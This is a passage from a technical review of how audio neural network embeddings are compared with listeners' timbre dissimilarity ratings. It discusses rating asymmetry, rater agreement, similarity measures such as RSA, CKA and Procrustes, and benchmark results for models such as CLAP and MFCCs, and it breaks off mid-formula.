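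Fifteen people, most with years of musical training, then tried to identify the sounds by choosing from a list. They named the recordings correctly 73% of the time. For 29 of the chimeras, the most common answer was an instrument on the list, usually one of the chimera's own ingredients. For 13 it was "unidentifiable", and for the other 28 it was "identifiable, but not in the list". People who chose this last answer had to describe what they heard, and 37% of the descriptions mentioned several instruments, such as a piano and trombone in unison. So crossing two sounds doesn't guarantee that listeners will hear one new instrument.

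The researchers kept the 14 least familiar chimeras. Their average familiarity was between 1.6 and 2.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.1 to 4.8 for the recordings. Twenty-four musicians then rated the dissimilarity of every pair in three sets of 14 sounds: the recordings, the chimeras, and a mixed set with seven of each. Each musician heard each pair in only one order, and the researchers balanced the orders across musicians. Another 24 musicians rated only the mixed set and heard every pair in both orders.

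The order of the sounds reliably affected ratings only for the 49 pairs that combined a recording with a chimera. Musicians rated the two sounds in these pairs as more different when the chimera came first. Both groups showed the effect (p < 0.001 in each).

This asymmetry is not quite the one the contrast model would predict. The researchers asked "How dissimilar are these two sounds?", which doesn't single out either sound. If listeners nevertheless compare the first sound to the second, a pair should seem more similar when an unfamiliar chimera comes before a familiar recording than when the recording comes first. The musicians' ratings showed the opposite. In an older Morse code experiment, which Tversky re-analysed, listeners more often judged two signals to be the same when the shorter one came first, as the contrast model predicts if longer signals are more prominent.

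Siedenburg and colleagues suggest that with richer sounds, the first sound may become the standard because hearing it affects how the ear and brain process the next one. The direction then fits the model, but only because someone swapped the roles after seeing the result. This explanation also doesn't settle whether the musicians heard the sounds differently or only judged them differently.

Symmetry within the other sets is less certain than it may appear. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the average rating in one order from the average in the other, then tested whether these differences averaged zero. This works well when every pair has a recording and a chimera, because the researchers can always subtract in the same direction. For pairs among the 14 recordings, the direction depends on the order in which the researchers happened to list the instruments. If a trumpet followed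 by a bassoon seemed more similar than the reverse, and another pair had the opposite bias, the two could cancel out. *Ordinal Characterization of Similarity Judgments* (2023) offers a more general check, an index of how consistent a whole set of judgments is with symmetry.

Still, the results don't show that timbre ratings in general fail to behave like distances. There was no sign of a systematic asymmetry among ordinary instruments, which make up most of the existing timbre data. Siedenburg and colleagues call the comparison of familiar recordings with unfamiliar chimeras "rather pathological". Even Tversky accepted that symmetry holds in many contexts and is a useful approximation in others.

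### What instrument categories add

To find out whether instrument categories also affect ratings of ordinary recordings, the researchers used acoustic differences between pairs of sounds to predict how dissimilar the musicians found them. They took 34 measurements of each sound, including attack time and spectral centroid. Many of the measurements overlap, so they used a form of regression that first condensed them into two combined variables.

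For the recordings, the acoustic measurements accounted for 79% of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.79). Adding four yes-or-no differences between the instruments raised R² to 0.88. These were whether the two instruments belonged to different families, whether only one produced a sustained sound, whether players set them vibrating in different ways (by plucking or blowing, for example), and whether different things vibrated, such as a string or a column of air. The four differences alone gave an R² of 0.70 or 0.77, depending on which of the paper's two figures is correct.

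Musicians rated the marimba and vibraphone as more alike than the acoustic model predicted, and the harp and trumpet as less alike. The marimba and vibraphone are both struck bars, while the harp and trumpet differ in all four categories. This fits the idea that listeners partly compare the instruments as well as the sounds. But instrument family correlated with all 34 acoustic measurements, so the categories may reflect acoustic qualities that the measurements capture poorly. The researchers think this unlikely because the categories are so crude. Fourteen of the 105 comparisons also paired a sound with itself, and these are easy to predict and probably raise all the R² values.

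The acoustic model fitted to the recordings also predicted much of the variation (57%) in ratings of the chimeras, which were new sounds. For the mixed set, a model with acoustic measurements alone reached 0.83, and adding categories raised this to 0.86, an improvement that could easily be chance. Only 21 pairs in that set consisted of two real instruments, so most of the categories didn't apply to the rest.

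Similarity judgments can depend on categories and still fit a spatial model. For example, suppose the distance between two instruments is 0 if they belong to the same family and 1 if they don't. This distance satisfies symmetry and the triangle inequality, and some of an embedding's axes could separate strings from brass in this way. A network's distances could therefore match listeners' judgments partly because the network recognizes instruments, even if it represents finer differences in timbre poorly.

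### What a symmetric distance misses

Suppose listeners give a recording followed by a chimera an average rating of 5, and the same two sounds in the opposite order an average of 6. A symmetric distance has to predict the same number for both orders. The best choice is 5.5, which is wrong by half a point each time. Some experimenters average the ratings for the two orders, which makes the target 5.5, so the score no longer reflects this error.

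When Siedenburg and colleagues fitted their acoustic model to the mixed set, R² was 0.83 with ratings averaged over the two orders and 0.73 with the orders kept separate. Some of that drop is due to noise rather than asymmetry, because each separate average rests on half as many ratings. Of the terms they added for the order of the sounds, only the one for a chimera followed by a recording had a reliable effect, and it increased the predicted difference. A model of such ratings could therefore keep a symmetric distance and add a correction for order.

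### How closely listeners agree

Musicians also agreed much less about the pairs that combined a recording with a chimera. For the other sets and types of pair, the average correlation between two musicians' ratings was 0.6 to 0.8 in the first group and somewhat lower in the second. For the combined pairs, it fell to about 0.3 in both groups. Siedenburg and colleagues conclude that the musicians no longer shared a frame of reference. One may have compared brightness while another focused on how artificial the chimera sounded. Part of the drop could also have occurred because the combined pairs differed less from one another, which lowers correlations.

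Low agreement between individuals doesn't necessarily make their average unreliable. The Spearman-Brown formula, a standard result from the theory of testing, gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

R = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Here r is the average correlation between two raters, and R is the expected correlation between the average of k raters and the average of another k raters like them. With 24 raters and r = 0.3, R is 7.2/7.9, or about 0.91.

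This limits how well any model can do. A model that perfectly predicted the average rating from an unlimited number of such listeners would have an expected correlation of √R with the average of k listeners and √r with a single listener.

| Correlation between two raters | Number of raters | Reliability of their average | Perfect model against the average | Perfect model against one rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
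| 0.7 | 24 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 24 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 6 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

The less listeners agree, the harder it is to predict one listener's ratings compared with the average. The number of raters also changes what counts as a good result. With six raters who agree this little, a correlation of 0.85 may be as high as a model can get, whereas with 24 raters there would be some room for improvement.

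The two groups' average ratings of the mixed set correlated at 0.94, so averages can be stable. But that figure covers all the pairs in the set, including those on which individuals agreed well.

The formula treats disagreement between listeners as random variation around a shared view, but the classes of listeners in the 1995 experiment suggest that some of it is systematic. If half the listeners always rate a pair as 3 and the other half always rate it as 7, the average in any large group will be close to 5, a rating no listener gave. The limit of 0.55 applies to a single set of distances used for everyone, so a model that adjusted its weights to suit each listener could do better.

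### Why hybrids are a hard case

Someone who interpolates between a flute and a cello will probably compare the result with those two instruments. If the new sound has no recognizable source, this is much like comparing a chimera with a recording. The musicians agreed least on those comparisons, and their ratings were asymmetric. A distance that predicts ratings of ordinary instruments could therefore predict less well how people judge the sounds in between, even if the decoder works correctly.

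The order of playback could also mislead an experimenter. Suppose the hybrid is equally far from both instruments, and the invented ratings are the same as before, 5 when the recording comes first and 6 when the hybrid does. A listener who hears the flute, then the hybrid, then the cello will rate the first step as 5 and the second as 6, so the hybrid will seem closer to the flute. Playing the sequence backwards will make it seem closer to the cello. Listening tests of interpolated sounds can avoid this by using both orders.

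Not every hybrid will cause these problems. The researchers chose the chimeras that people found least familiar, and many of the 56 they left out reminded listeners of real instruments. A smooth morph that could pass for an unusual woodwind might behave more like a recording. Nobody rated sounds that ran in small steps from one instrument to another, so we can't tell from the results how familiar a hybrid has to be before order stops mattering.

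## How agreement between a model and listeners is scored

Researchers can compute an alignment score from listeners' ratings and a model's distances in many ways, and the method they choose can determine which model scores highest.

### From recordings to distances

Researchers first run each recording through the network to get an embedding. Every layer produces a different one, so they have to choose a layer. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, compared speech and audio networks with simpler spectral measurements, which have no layers to choose from. Reporting each network at its best layer accounted for 46% of the networks' apparent advantage over the spectral measurements.

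Many networks divide a recording into short windows and produce a list of numbers for each window, so a longer sound gets a longer embedding. To compare sounds of different lengths, Tian and colleagues either averaged the embedding over time or added silence to the end of the shorter recording. Averaging discards the order of events, so a note that starts bright and turns dull can get the same average as one that does the reverse. Adding silence can make a difference in length look like a difference in timbre. For example, if a network outputs 2 for each window of a steady tone and 0 for silence, a tone that lasts two windows becomes (2, 2, 0, 0) after padding, and the same tone held for four windows is (2, 2, 2, 2). The Euclidean distance between them is 2.8, although the two tones have the same average without padding.

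Other networks accept only recordings of a fixed length. One CLAP model takes ten seconds of sound, but John Grey's 1977 tones last about 0.27 seconds, so about 97% of what the network receives is silence.

Researchers then compute a Euclidean or cosine distance for every pair. Tian and colleagues had two ways of handling length, two distances and five alignment scores, so they could get 20 results for a single kind of embedding.

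Distances and ratings also come in different units, so researchers often rescale both to run from 0 to 1 within each set of sounds. A simple way is to subtract the smallest value and divide by the range. Distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4 then become 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If the last distance were 13, the middle two would become 0.08 and 0.17, so one extreme distance can change the other rescaled values, though not their order.

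### Errors, orders and triplets

The simplest score is the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (1/P) Σ |mₚ − hₚ|

Here mₚ and hₚ are the model's and the listeners' rescaled values for pair p, and P is the number of pairs. A lower MAE means closer agreement. MAE doesn't measure whether the model gets the order right, since an error of 0.1 counts the same whether or not it makes the wrong sound seem closer.

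Tian and colleagues' other four scores compare how the model and the listeners rank sounds by their distance from a reference sound. Each score is averaged over all reference sounds.

Spearman's correlation uses the difference in rank, rᵢ, for each of the n other sounds:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ rᵢ² / [n(n² − 1)]

Kendall's correlation takes the other sounds two at a time and counts how often the model and the listeners agree (C) or disagree (D) about which is closer to the reference:

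τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Both formulas assume that there are no ties, ignore how large the distances are, and run from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Spearman's correlation falls more when a sound is many places out of position.

Normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) comes from research on search engines, where errors near the top of a list of results matter most. Let gᵢ be the listeners' similarity to the reference, which is one minus the rescaled rating, for the sound that the model puts in place i. Then

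DCG = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

and NDCG is this sum divided by its value for the listeners' own order. It largely ignores mistakes among distant sounds.

Triplet agreement is the share of cases in which the model and the listeners agree on which of two sounds is closer to a third. A margin excludes cases where the two ratings are nearly equal. Tian and colleagues set it at 0.1 on the rescaled ratings, to imitate the smallest difference that people notice. The score does not measure the size of the differences in the remaining cases.

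Suppose listeners rate four sounds, relative to one reference, as 0, 0.5, 0.65 and 1. Model A cubes these values and gives 0, 0.125, 0.275 and 1. Model B swaps the middle two and gives 0, 0.65, 0.5 and 1.

| Score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| MAE (lower is better) | 0.19 | 0.075 |
| Spearman | 1 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1 | 0.67 |
| NDCG | 1 | 0.99 |
| Triplet agreement, margin 0.1 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
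| Triplet agreement, margin 0.2 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Model B has the better MAE, but model A does better on most of the other scores. The two models tie with a margin of 0.2 because listeners rated the swapped sounds only 0.15 apart. The swap barely lowers NDCG, but swapping the two nearest sounds instead would lower it to 0.88.

Which model is more useful depends on the task. A musician looking for the nearest sample needs only the right order, so model A is enough. Someone who wants equal steps in distance to sound equally large also needs the sizes of the distances to be right. Model A's errors are easier to fix, though, because taking cube roots of its distances removes them all, while no adjustment that preserves the order of model B's distances can undo the swap.

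Joint time-frequency scattering, a hand-designed description of how a sound's spectrum changes over time, is a real example similar to model A. Tian and colleagues found that it did moderately well on the order-based scores but poorly on MAE, and they suggest that its distances are stretched unevenly relative to human perception.

The four order-based scores overlap, so they provide less evidence than four independent scores would. Tian and colleagues left Spearman and Kendall out of their charts because both ranked the models almost exactly as triplet agreement did. With no ties and no margin, Kendall's correlation equals twice the triplet agreement, minus one. Random guessing therefore gives a triplet agreement of 50% and a Kendall correlation of zero. *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings* (2026) reports that mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarize a sound's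 spectrum without any learning, match listeners' judgments on 68.7% of triplets, which corresponds to a Kendall correlation of only about 0.37.

Scores that use one reference sound at a time never compare two pairs that have no sound in common. Suppose listeners rate sounds A and B as 1 apart, C and D as 2 apart, and all other pairs as 5 apart, and a model swaps the first two distances. Every sound still has the right nearest neighbour, so the model gets a perfect score even though it is wrong about which pair is most alike.

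Representational similarity analysis (RSA) detects this error. It lists the model's distances for all pairs, lists the listeners' ratings in the same order, and correlates the two lists, usually with Spearman's formula, which also ignores the size of the differences. RSA needs only one number per pair from the model and one from the listeners. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare people with language models that had rated the same 2,211 pairs of words.

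### Comparing whole maps

Other measures compare the positions of the sounds. To use them with listeners' ratings, researchers usually convert the ratings into a map with multidimensional scaling, so the score also depends on how well the map fits the ratings.

A Procrustes fit moves, rotates, reflects and resizes one map to match another as closely as possible. With both maps centred on zero, the remaining misfit is

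m² = min Σ ‖xᵢ − c Q yᵢ‖²

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the positions of sound i on the two maps, Q is a rotation or reflection, and c is a change of size. In the usual version the analyst first scales each map so that its squared coordinates sum to 1. The misfit then runs from 0 for maps of identical shape to 1 for maps with nothing in common. The measure ignores the original position, orientation and size of the maps, but stretching just one axis changes it.

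Tucker's congruence coefficient compares the sounds' positions along one axis of each map, often after a Procrustes rotation has matched the axes:

φ = Σ xᵢyᵢ / √(Σ xᵢ² Σ yᵢ²)

The congruence coefficient ignores the scale of each axis, so doubling every position on one axis doesn't change it. It also doesn't subtract the average position, so it can be high even when two axes put the sounds in opposite orders. For example, three sounds at 10, 11 and 12 on one axis and at 12, 11 and 10 on the other have a congruence of 0.99. Subtracting each axis's average first would give −1.

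Centered kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting the average embedding. It then fills a table for each space with the inner product of every two sounds, which is the sum of the products of their coordinates. If these tables are K and L,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced CKA to compare neural networks and noted that this form of it equals an older statistic called the RV coefficient. Like a Procrustes fit, CKA ignores rotation, reflection and overall size. Unlike rank-based RSA, it depends on the relative sizes of the distances. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that two spaces can have all their distances in the same order and still differ under CKA, so a model that cubed every distance could get a lower CKA score.

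*Perceptual Similarities in Neural Timbre Embeddings* (Hayes, Brosnahan and colleagues, 2020) used three of these measures on the same data. Thirty people rated the dissimilarity of every pair of 12 synthesized sounds, and the researchers made a three-dimensional map from the ratings. Twenty-four of the raters also scored the sounds on 30 adjectives, which gave a two-dimensional map. The researchers compared each map with an embedding of the same number of dimensions from Mel2Mel, a network that synthesizes notes and learned its embeddings only by reconstructing sounds. The last column of the table is a modified RV coefficient, which leaves out each sound's product with itself.

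| Listeners' map | Congruence | Misfit m² (lower is better) | Modified RV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissimilarity ratings, 3 dimensions | 0.923 | 0.721 | 0.325 |
| Adjectives, 2 dimensions | 0.884 | 0.439 | 0.683 |

The map made from dissimilarity ratings has higher congruence, but the adjective map scores much better on the other two measures. Hayes and colleagues cite a guideline that treats a congruence from 0.83 to 0.95 as significant. But a misfit of 0.721 means that even the best possible rotation leaves most of the variation in position unexplained. With only 12 sounds in three dimensions, even unrelated maps can fit partly by chance. The researchers marked only the adjective map's misfit as statistically significant. They concluded that the spaces had significant similarities but called the results inconclusive.

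The measures can diverge like this when two maps agree along each axis but differ in the relative lengths of the axes. Suppose the sounds on one map spread three times as widely along the first axis as along the second, and the reverse is true on the other map. If the sounds' positions on the two axes are uncorrelated and otherwise match perfectly, the congruence of each axis is 1, but m² is 0.64 and CKA is only 0.22. Hayes and colleagues published no axis lengths, so this may not be what happened. If it was, the network represented the right qualities but weighted them incorrectly.

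### Confounds, dominant dimensions and outliers

A high score doesn't show that a network uses the same qualities as people. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one network to sort photographs into ten categories. They then trained others on copies in which the position of a single pixel gave away the category. These networks sorted the altered photographs perfectly but did little better than chance without the pixel. For one of these networks, the researchers had placed the pixels close together when the original network represented the categories as similar. On the altered photographs, the RSA score between that network and the original was about as high as between two normally trained networks. In another experiment, a network that relied on a small patch matched recordings from a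 macaque's visual cortex as well as an ordinary network did.

Timbre data contain confounds of this kind. In the 1995 experiment, for example, a sound's position on the attack axis was linked to how long it stayed near its peak, so a network that measured only this duration could place the sounds along that axis much as listeners do. Researchers can try to correct for known confounds, and *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) offers versions of RSA and CKA for this purpose. But Dujmović and colleagues warn that such corrections may not be enough when the confounds are unknown.

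CKA also depends heavily on the dimensions along which the sounds are most spread out. For example, brightness might spread the sounds on a listeners' map three times as widely as attack, with the two qualities uncorrelated. A model that matched brightness perfectly but left out attack would still have a CKA of 0.994. Its Procrustes misfit would be 0.10, which is at least a small sign that something is missing.

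Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, found the same weakness with real data. They gradually adjusted random numbers to raise their similarity to recordings from monkeys' brains. When they maximized CKA, the numbers matched the widest dimension of the recordings long before the narrower ones. In one experiment, CKA got close to 1 while the numbers still held less information than the recordings about whether the monkey was attending to colour or motion. Procrustes scores reflected the narrower dimensions much earlier. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows a related problem with RSA, which can mislead when some features dominate a network's representation.

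Moving a single sound can also sharply lower a CKA score. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the score between a set of embeddings and a copy with one point moved far away. For 18 sounds spread evenly over three dimensions, the formula gives a drop from 1 to about 0.1. RSA with ranks would stay at roughly 0.8, because only 17 of the 153 pairs involve the sound that moved. The network might still behave exactly as before, because its next layer could ignore the direction of the move.

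Timbre sets also have few sounds, while embeddings have many numbers. Random points in a space with hundreds of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated sets can score high on centered kernel alignment (CKA). For 18 sounds and 512 numbers per embedding, two unrelated random sets have an expected CKA of about 0.97. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a corrected version of CKA.

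Comparing such an embedding with a low-dimensional map creates the opposite problem. The embedding might contain the listeners' three-dimensional map exactly, along with a lot of unrelated variation. Uncorrected CKA would then be at most about √(3/18), or 0.41, according to a formula in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025). A random embedding would score about the same if the map's axes were equally long.

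### Replies to the criticisms

Some of these criticisms matter less for timbre than for neuroscience. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) argues that standard scores can't distinguish networks with the same internal circuits from networks that only produce the same overall output. Someone searching a sample library needs the network's distances to be right, but doesn't need the network to work as the ear does. Confounds are still a problem, because a network that relies on one will give wrong distances for new sounds where the confound is absent.

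CKA also has a mathematical defence. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, consider predicting a target value for each sound, such as how woody it is, from a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding. With a penalty on large weights, CKA equals the average agreement between the two spaces' predictions over random sets of targets, scaled so that the maximum is 1. A high score therefore means that the two spaces support similar predictions on average across all possible targets, but a musician may care about only one. The model that ignored attack had a CKA of 0.994 and would be useless for finding sounds with a sharp attack.

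Harvey and colleagues also prove that a small Procrustes distance guarantees similar predictions on average, but the converse doesn't hold. Cloos and colleagues found a similar pattern in one set of brain recordings, where a high Procrustes score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. Procrustes is safer than CKA for someone who wants to avoid false reassurance.

Low scores can also be misleading. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to zero, because either one may duplicate features, rescale them or add redundant ones. The theory predicts a nearly perfect CKA once these differences are removed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) similarly finds that, in simple linear networks, RSA reliably reflects shared function only when some constraint forces a unique pattern of similarities. An ordinary reconstruction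 loss doesn't impose such a constraint, because it permits the stretched axes described earlier.

### Tests of the measures themselves

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, point out that popular measures disagree even about whether networks that differ only in their random starting values learn similar representations. Which measure is best depends on the test. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, tested how well four measures separated 35 image networks into families with similar designs and training. They scored each measure by subtracting the average similarity between families from the average within families, then dividing by the typical spread in similarity. RSA came first at 3.95 and Procrustes third at 3.03, while a measure that allows any linear mapping between the spaces came last at 2.02. Wu and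 colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes networks from the same family should be more alike. The test also doesn't show which measure best captures agreement with people.

Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations, most of them from audio networks, with phoneticians' two-dimensional map of vowels in fifteen languages. The map places vowels by the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract and doesn't depend on any of the models under test. RSA, CKA and Procrustes ranked the 27 representations in nearly the same order, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Without the untrained and image-based networks that served as controls, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91.

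The choice of vowels mattered more than the choice of measure. The advantage of trained networks over simple spectral features was about 0.05, but it differed by 0.146 on average between two random selections of five English vowels. The rankings of the trained networks and spectral features from two selections had a correlation of 0.31 with five vowels and 0.84 with fourteen. Most timbre sets have between 11 and 24 sounds, so their rankings should be closer to the stability seen with fourteen vowels. They may be less stable than that, however, because each point on a timbre map usually comes from a single recording, while each vowel's position was an average over many.

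None of these measures has a universal threshold for a good score. Cloos and colleagues looked for the score at which their adjusted data held nearly as much information about the task as the brain recordings did. In one experiment, that score ranged from below 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. For Procrustes, 0.5 was enough in one experiment, but more than 0.8 was needed in another. Disagreement among raters also limits how high a model can score against listeners.

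Untrained networks give a baseline for judging a trained network's score. In the vowel study, trained speech and audio networks had a median RSA of 0.90, but untrained networks with random weights still reached 0.50, and a network trained only on images reached 0.33. An RSA of 0.5 in that study was therefore no evidence that a network had learned anything about vowels.

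## How well current audio models match timbre ratings

Well-known audio models match listeners' judgments of which of two notes sounds closer to a third note in roughly 60 to 72% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. MFCCs, which involve no learning, match them in 69%. Most of this evidence comes from one benchmark, the 21 sets of ratings that Tian and colleagues assembled.

### The benchmark

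The sets come from 11 published studies and include orchestral recordings, digitally edited hybrids, a simulated clarinet and synthesizer tones. The total of 334 sounds includes more than 80 that repeat a sound from another set, because each set is counted separately. For example, Greek and English listeners rated the same 24 sounds, which count as 48.

Larger sets also count for more in the scores. Mean absolute error averages over pairs, and a set of 24 sounds has 276 pairs while a set of 11 has 55. The imbalance is smaller for the order-based scores, which average over reference sounds.

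Tian and colleagues compared 18 representations. Three are fixed calculations, twelve come from existing networks, and three come from the network they trained to recover synthesizer settings. These were the main results:

| Representation | What it is | Match with listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Style embedding from CLAP | averages and spreads of activity inside the network | best overall |
| Style embeddings from the synthesizer network | the same idea, different network | better than that network's ordinary embedding |
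| MFCCs | 40 numbers describing the shape of the spectrum | better than many trained networks |
| Encodec | a network that compresses audio, in 24k and 48k versions | 24k better than 48k |
| Time-frequency scattering | a fixed description of changes in the spectrum | moderate on order, poor on size |
| CDPAM | a network trained on judgments of distorted speech | poor |
| Multi-scale spectrograms | spectrograms at six resolutions, compared directly | poor |

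The best-performing embedding, a style embedding from CLAP, was added after the draft by Tian and colleagues was reviewed. In the published reviews, one reviewer complained that the improvement over MFCCs was marginal and suggested computing style embeddings from CLAP as well. The final paper includes them and describes the best one as markedly superior to everything else. Another reviewer wanted results for each set, which the final paper doesn't give, and warned that many fields wouldn't call a correlation of 0.4 high.

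### How a style embedding works

Computer vision researchers developed style embeddings to copy the look of one image, such as a painting, onto another. The audio version starts from a spectrogram, a grid of a sound's energy at each time and frequency. A convolutional layer slides many small filters over the grid. Each filter responds to one local pattern, such as a sudden onset, and its responses at all positions make up a channel.

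Let Fᵢₚ be the response of channel i at position p, and N the number of positions. One kind of style embedding, from Leon Gatys and colleagues, multiplies each pair of channels position by position and adds up the products:

Gᵢⱼ = Σₚ Fᵢₚ Fⱼₚ

The resulting table is called a Gram matrix. An entry is large when two patterns respond strongly in the same places. The other kind, from Xun Huang and Serge Belongie, keeps only the mean and standard deviation of each channel:

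μᵢ = (1/N) Σₚ Fᵢₚ  and  σᵢ = √[ (1/N) Σₚ (Fᵢₚ − μᵢ)² ]

With 512 channels, the Gram matrix has 262,144 entries, while Huang and Belongie's version has 1,024 numbers. The smaller version, computed from CLAP, performed best on the benchmark.

This small example has two channels and four positions in time. Sound B is the same as sound A but starts slightly later.

| Sound | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Means | Deviations | G₁₂ |
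|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.73, 1 | 8 |
| B | 0, 4, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 1.73, 1 | 8 |
| C | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 1.73, 1 | 0 |

Comparing the responses position by position puts A 6.3 from B but only 4 from C, even though B is a delayed copy of A. Both kinds of style embedding put A and B at the same point. The Gram matrix separates A from C because the two patterns coincide in A but not in C. The means and deviations are identical for all three sounds, so they can't separate A from C.

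Tian and colleagues computed these numbers at several depths and joined them, using five layers of the synthesizer network and nine blocks from the first three layers of CLAP. CLAP divides the spectrogram into patches instead of sliding filters over it, so they treated each patch as a position.

### Does ignoring position explain the result?

Tian and colleagues tried style embeddings because these embeddings don't depend on where in the spectrogram a pattern occurs, and because they combine simple patterns from early layers with more abstract ones from later layers.

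Ignoring position makes sense for time, since a note that starts a few milliseconds late has the same timbre. It makes less sense for frequency, because brightness depends on how high in frequency a sound's energy lies. A style embedding can still carry some of this information, because extra high harmonics activate filters at more positions and later layers respond to larger areas of the spectrogram.

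Other results on the benchmark suggest that ignoring position isn't the main advantage of the style embeddings. They did better than the same synthesizer network's ordinary embedding, which Tian and colleagues call the task embedding, even though that embedding averages over every position in the last layer. The Complex Autoencoder, which is designed to be insensitive to shifts in time and pitch, also scored below the style embeddings, though it was trained only on piano music.

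That leaves using earlier layers and including deviations as well as means. Research on whole songs supports including deviations. In *Music Similarity Estimation from Jukebox Embeddings*, Grafinger, Widmer and Schlüter (2026) described each song using the internal activity of Jukebox, a network that generates music. They tried averaging this activity over time and also keeping its covariances, which measure how the numbers vary together. The covariances are the entries of a Gram matrix divided by N, minus the products of the means. Distances that used the covariances were clearly better at finding songs of the same genre.

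A direct test for timbre would compare a style embedding with the position-by-position responses from the same layers. Tian and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so the cause of the improvement is still uncertain.

Style embeddings don't remove the effect of length either. The CLAP model they came from takes seven seconds of sound, so a one-second note fills a seventh of the input and silence fills the rest. If a channel responds with a to the note and s to silence, its mean is roughly (a + 6s)/7. For a two-second note with the same timbre, the mean is roughly (2a + 5s)/7. Comparisons between notes of equal length aren't affected much, because all the differences shrink by the same factor. But when lengths differ, the embedding could separate notes by duration. One reviewer raised this concern about adding silence in general, since some instruments ring longer than others.

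### Testing the other explanations

Tian and colleagues don't explain why MFCCs do so well, but a likely reason is that most of the experimenters kept pitch constant. Notes at the same pitch differ mainly in the relative strength of their harmonics, and MFCCs describe that pattern directly. MFCCs may do less well in a sample library with many pitches, because changing the pitch moves the harmonics.

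As a reviewer pointed out, pitch hardly varies in these data. Only the two sets with Greek and English listeners mix several pitches. Trouble with pitch therefore can't explain most of the poor results of multi-scale spectrograms. Tian and colleagues offer that explanation, citing earlier work showing that spectrogram distances handle pitch badly.

CDPAM's failure is more surprising because its training used human judgments. People had judged speech recordings with added noise, reverberation, compression and similar distortions. Tian and colleagues suggest that speech may be too different from music, or that a measure trained on one kind of change may not work for another, as researchers found with the image model DreamSim. We can't tell which from CDPAM's result, because its training differed from the benchmark in both the type of sound and the kind of change.

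The kind of change listeners judged seems to matter more than the kind of sound. Networks trained only on synthesizer tones do fairly well on this benchmark, which contains many acoustic instruments, so unfamiliar sounds aren't always a problem. But judgments about hiss on a spoken sentence contain no information about whether an oboe sounds closer to a clarinet or a horn. Training a model with CDPAM's design on judgments of distorted instrument notes would test this. If it still did badly on the benchmark, the problem would be the kind of change rather than the kind of sound.

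Encodec's two versions differ in several ways, including their training data. The 24k version was trained on many kinds of audio, and the 48k version only on music. Tian and colleagues suggest that broader training and stronger compression led the 24k version to discard irrelevant detail. They also point to Music2Latent, an autoencoder that compresses heavily, was trained on both music and speech, and matched listeners' ratings comparatively well.

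This is plausible, but comparing two models can't separate the effects of data, compression and sampling rate. The 48k version has to reproduce frequencies up to 24 kHz, while the 24k version stops at 12 kHz. The difference might even be accidental, since Tian and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each version. Encodec's reconstruction loss doesn't determine the distances in its internal space, so retraining the same version might change its score.

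Time-frequency scattering's poor MAE could be due to outliers rather than the uneven stretching mentioned earlier. When the benchmark rescales the distances in a set, one very distant sound squeezes all the other distances toward zero. If a single curve could convert scattering distances into ratings for every set, that would support the stretching explanation, but if each set needed its own curve, outliers would be more likely. Scattering may also contain more information than its plain distances capture, since Lostanlen et al. (2020) successfully used it as the starting point for a measure fitted to listeners' groupings of notes.

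Finally, Tian and colleagues say that the synthesizer network's task embedding "overfits" as training continues, but a better description is that it becomes specialized for recovering settings, which don't change in step with what people hear. Overfitting usually means that a network gets better on its training examples but worse on new ones from the same source. That doesn't seem to have happened here, because errors on held-out synthesizer sounds levelled off and did not rise.

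The style embeddings from the same network matched the timbre ratings well early in training and continued to do so. Tian and colleagues used versions from the first of 100 passes through the training data, choosing them with some of the ratings and testing them on the rest. They did not use the ratings to choose versions of the existing networks, so the comparison may favor the versions they chose.

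### What 70% agreement means

In August 2026, *FM Synthesizer Audio-Parameter Shared Embeddings* added figures on the same benchmark. The researchers trained audio networks using 31,443 presets from the Yamaha DX7, a frequency modulation (FM) synthesizer, all played at middle C. They trained them to place each sound near the settings that produced it. They then measured triplet agreement for their networks, LAION-CLAP, MFCCs, and PANNs, a network trained to label everyday sounds.

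The table translates these percentages into two other quantities. In a set of 14 sounds, each reference leaves 13 others, which form 78 pairs to put in order. The table gives the number of pairs that would be in the wrong order if all 78 counted. It also gives a rough correlation r, using the formula

agreement = ½ + arcsin(r)/π

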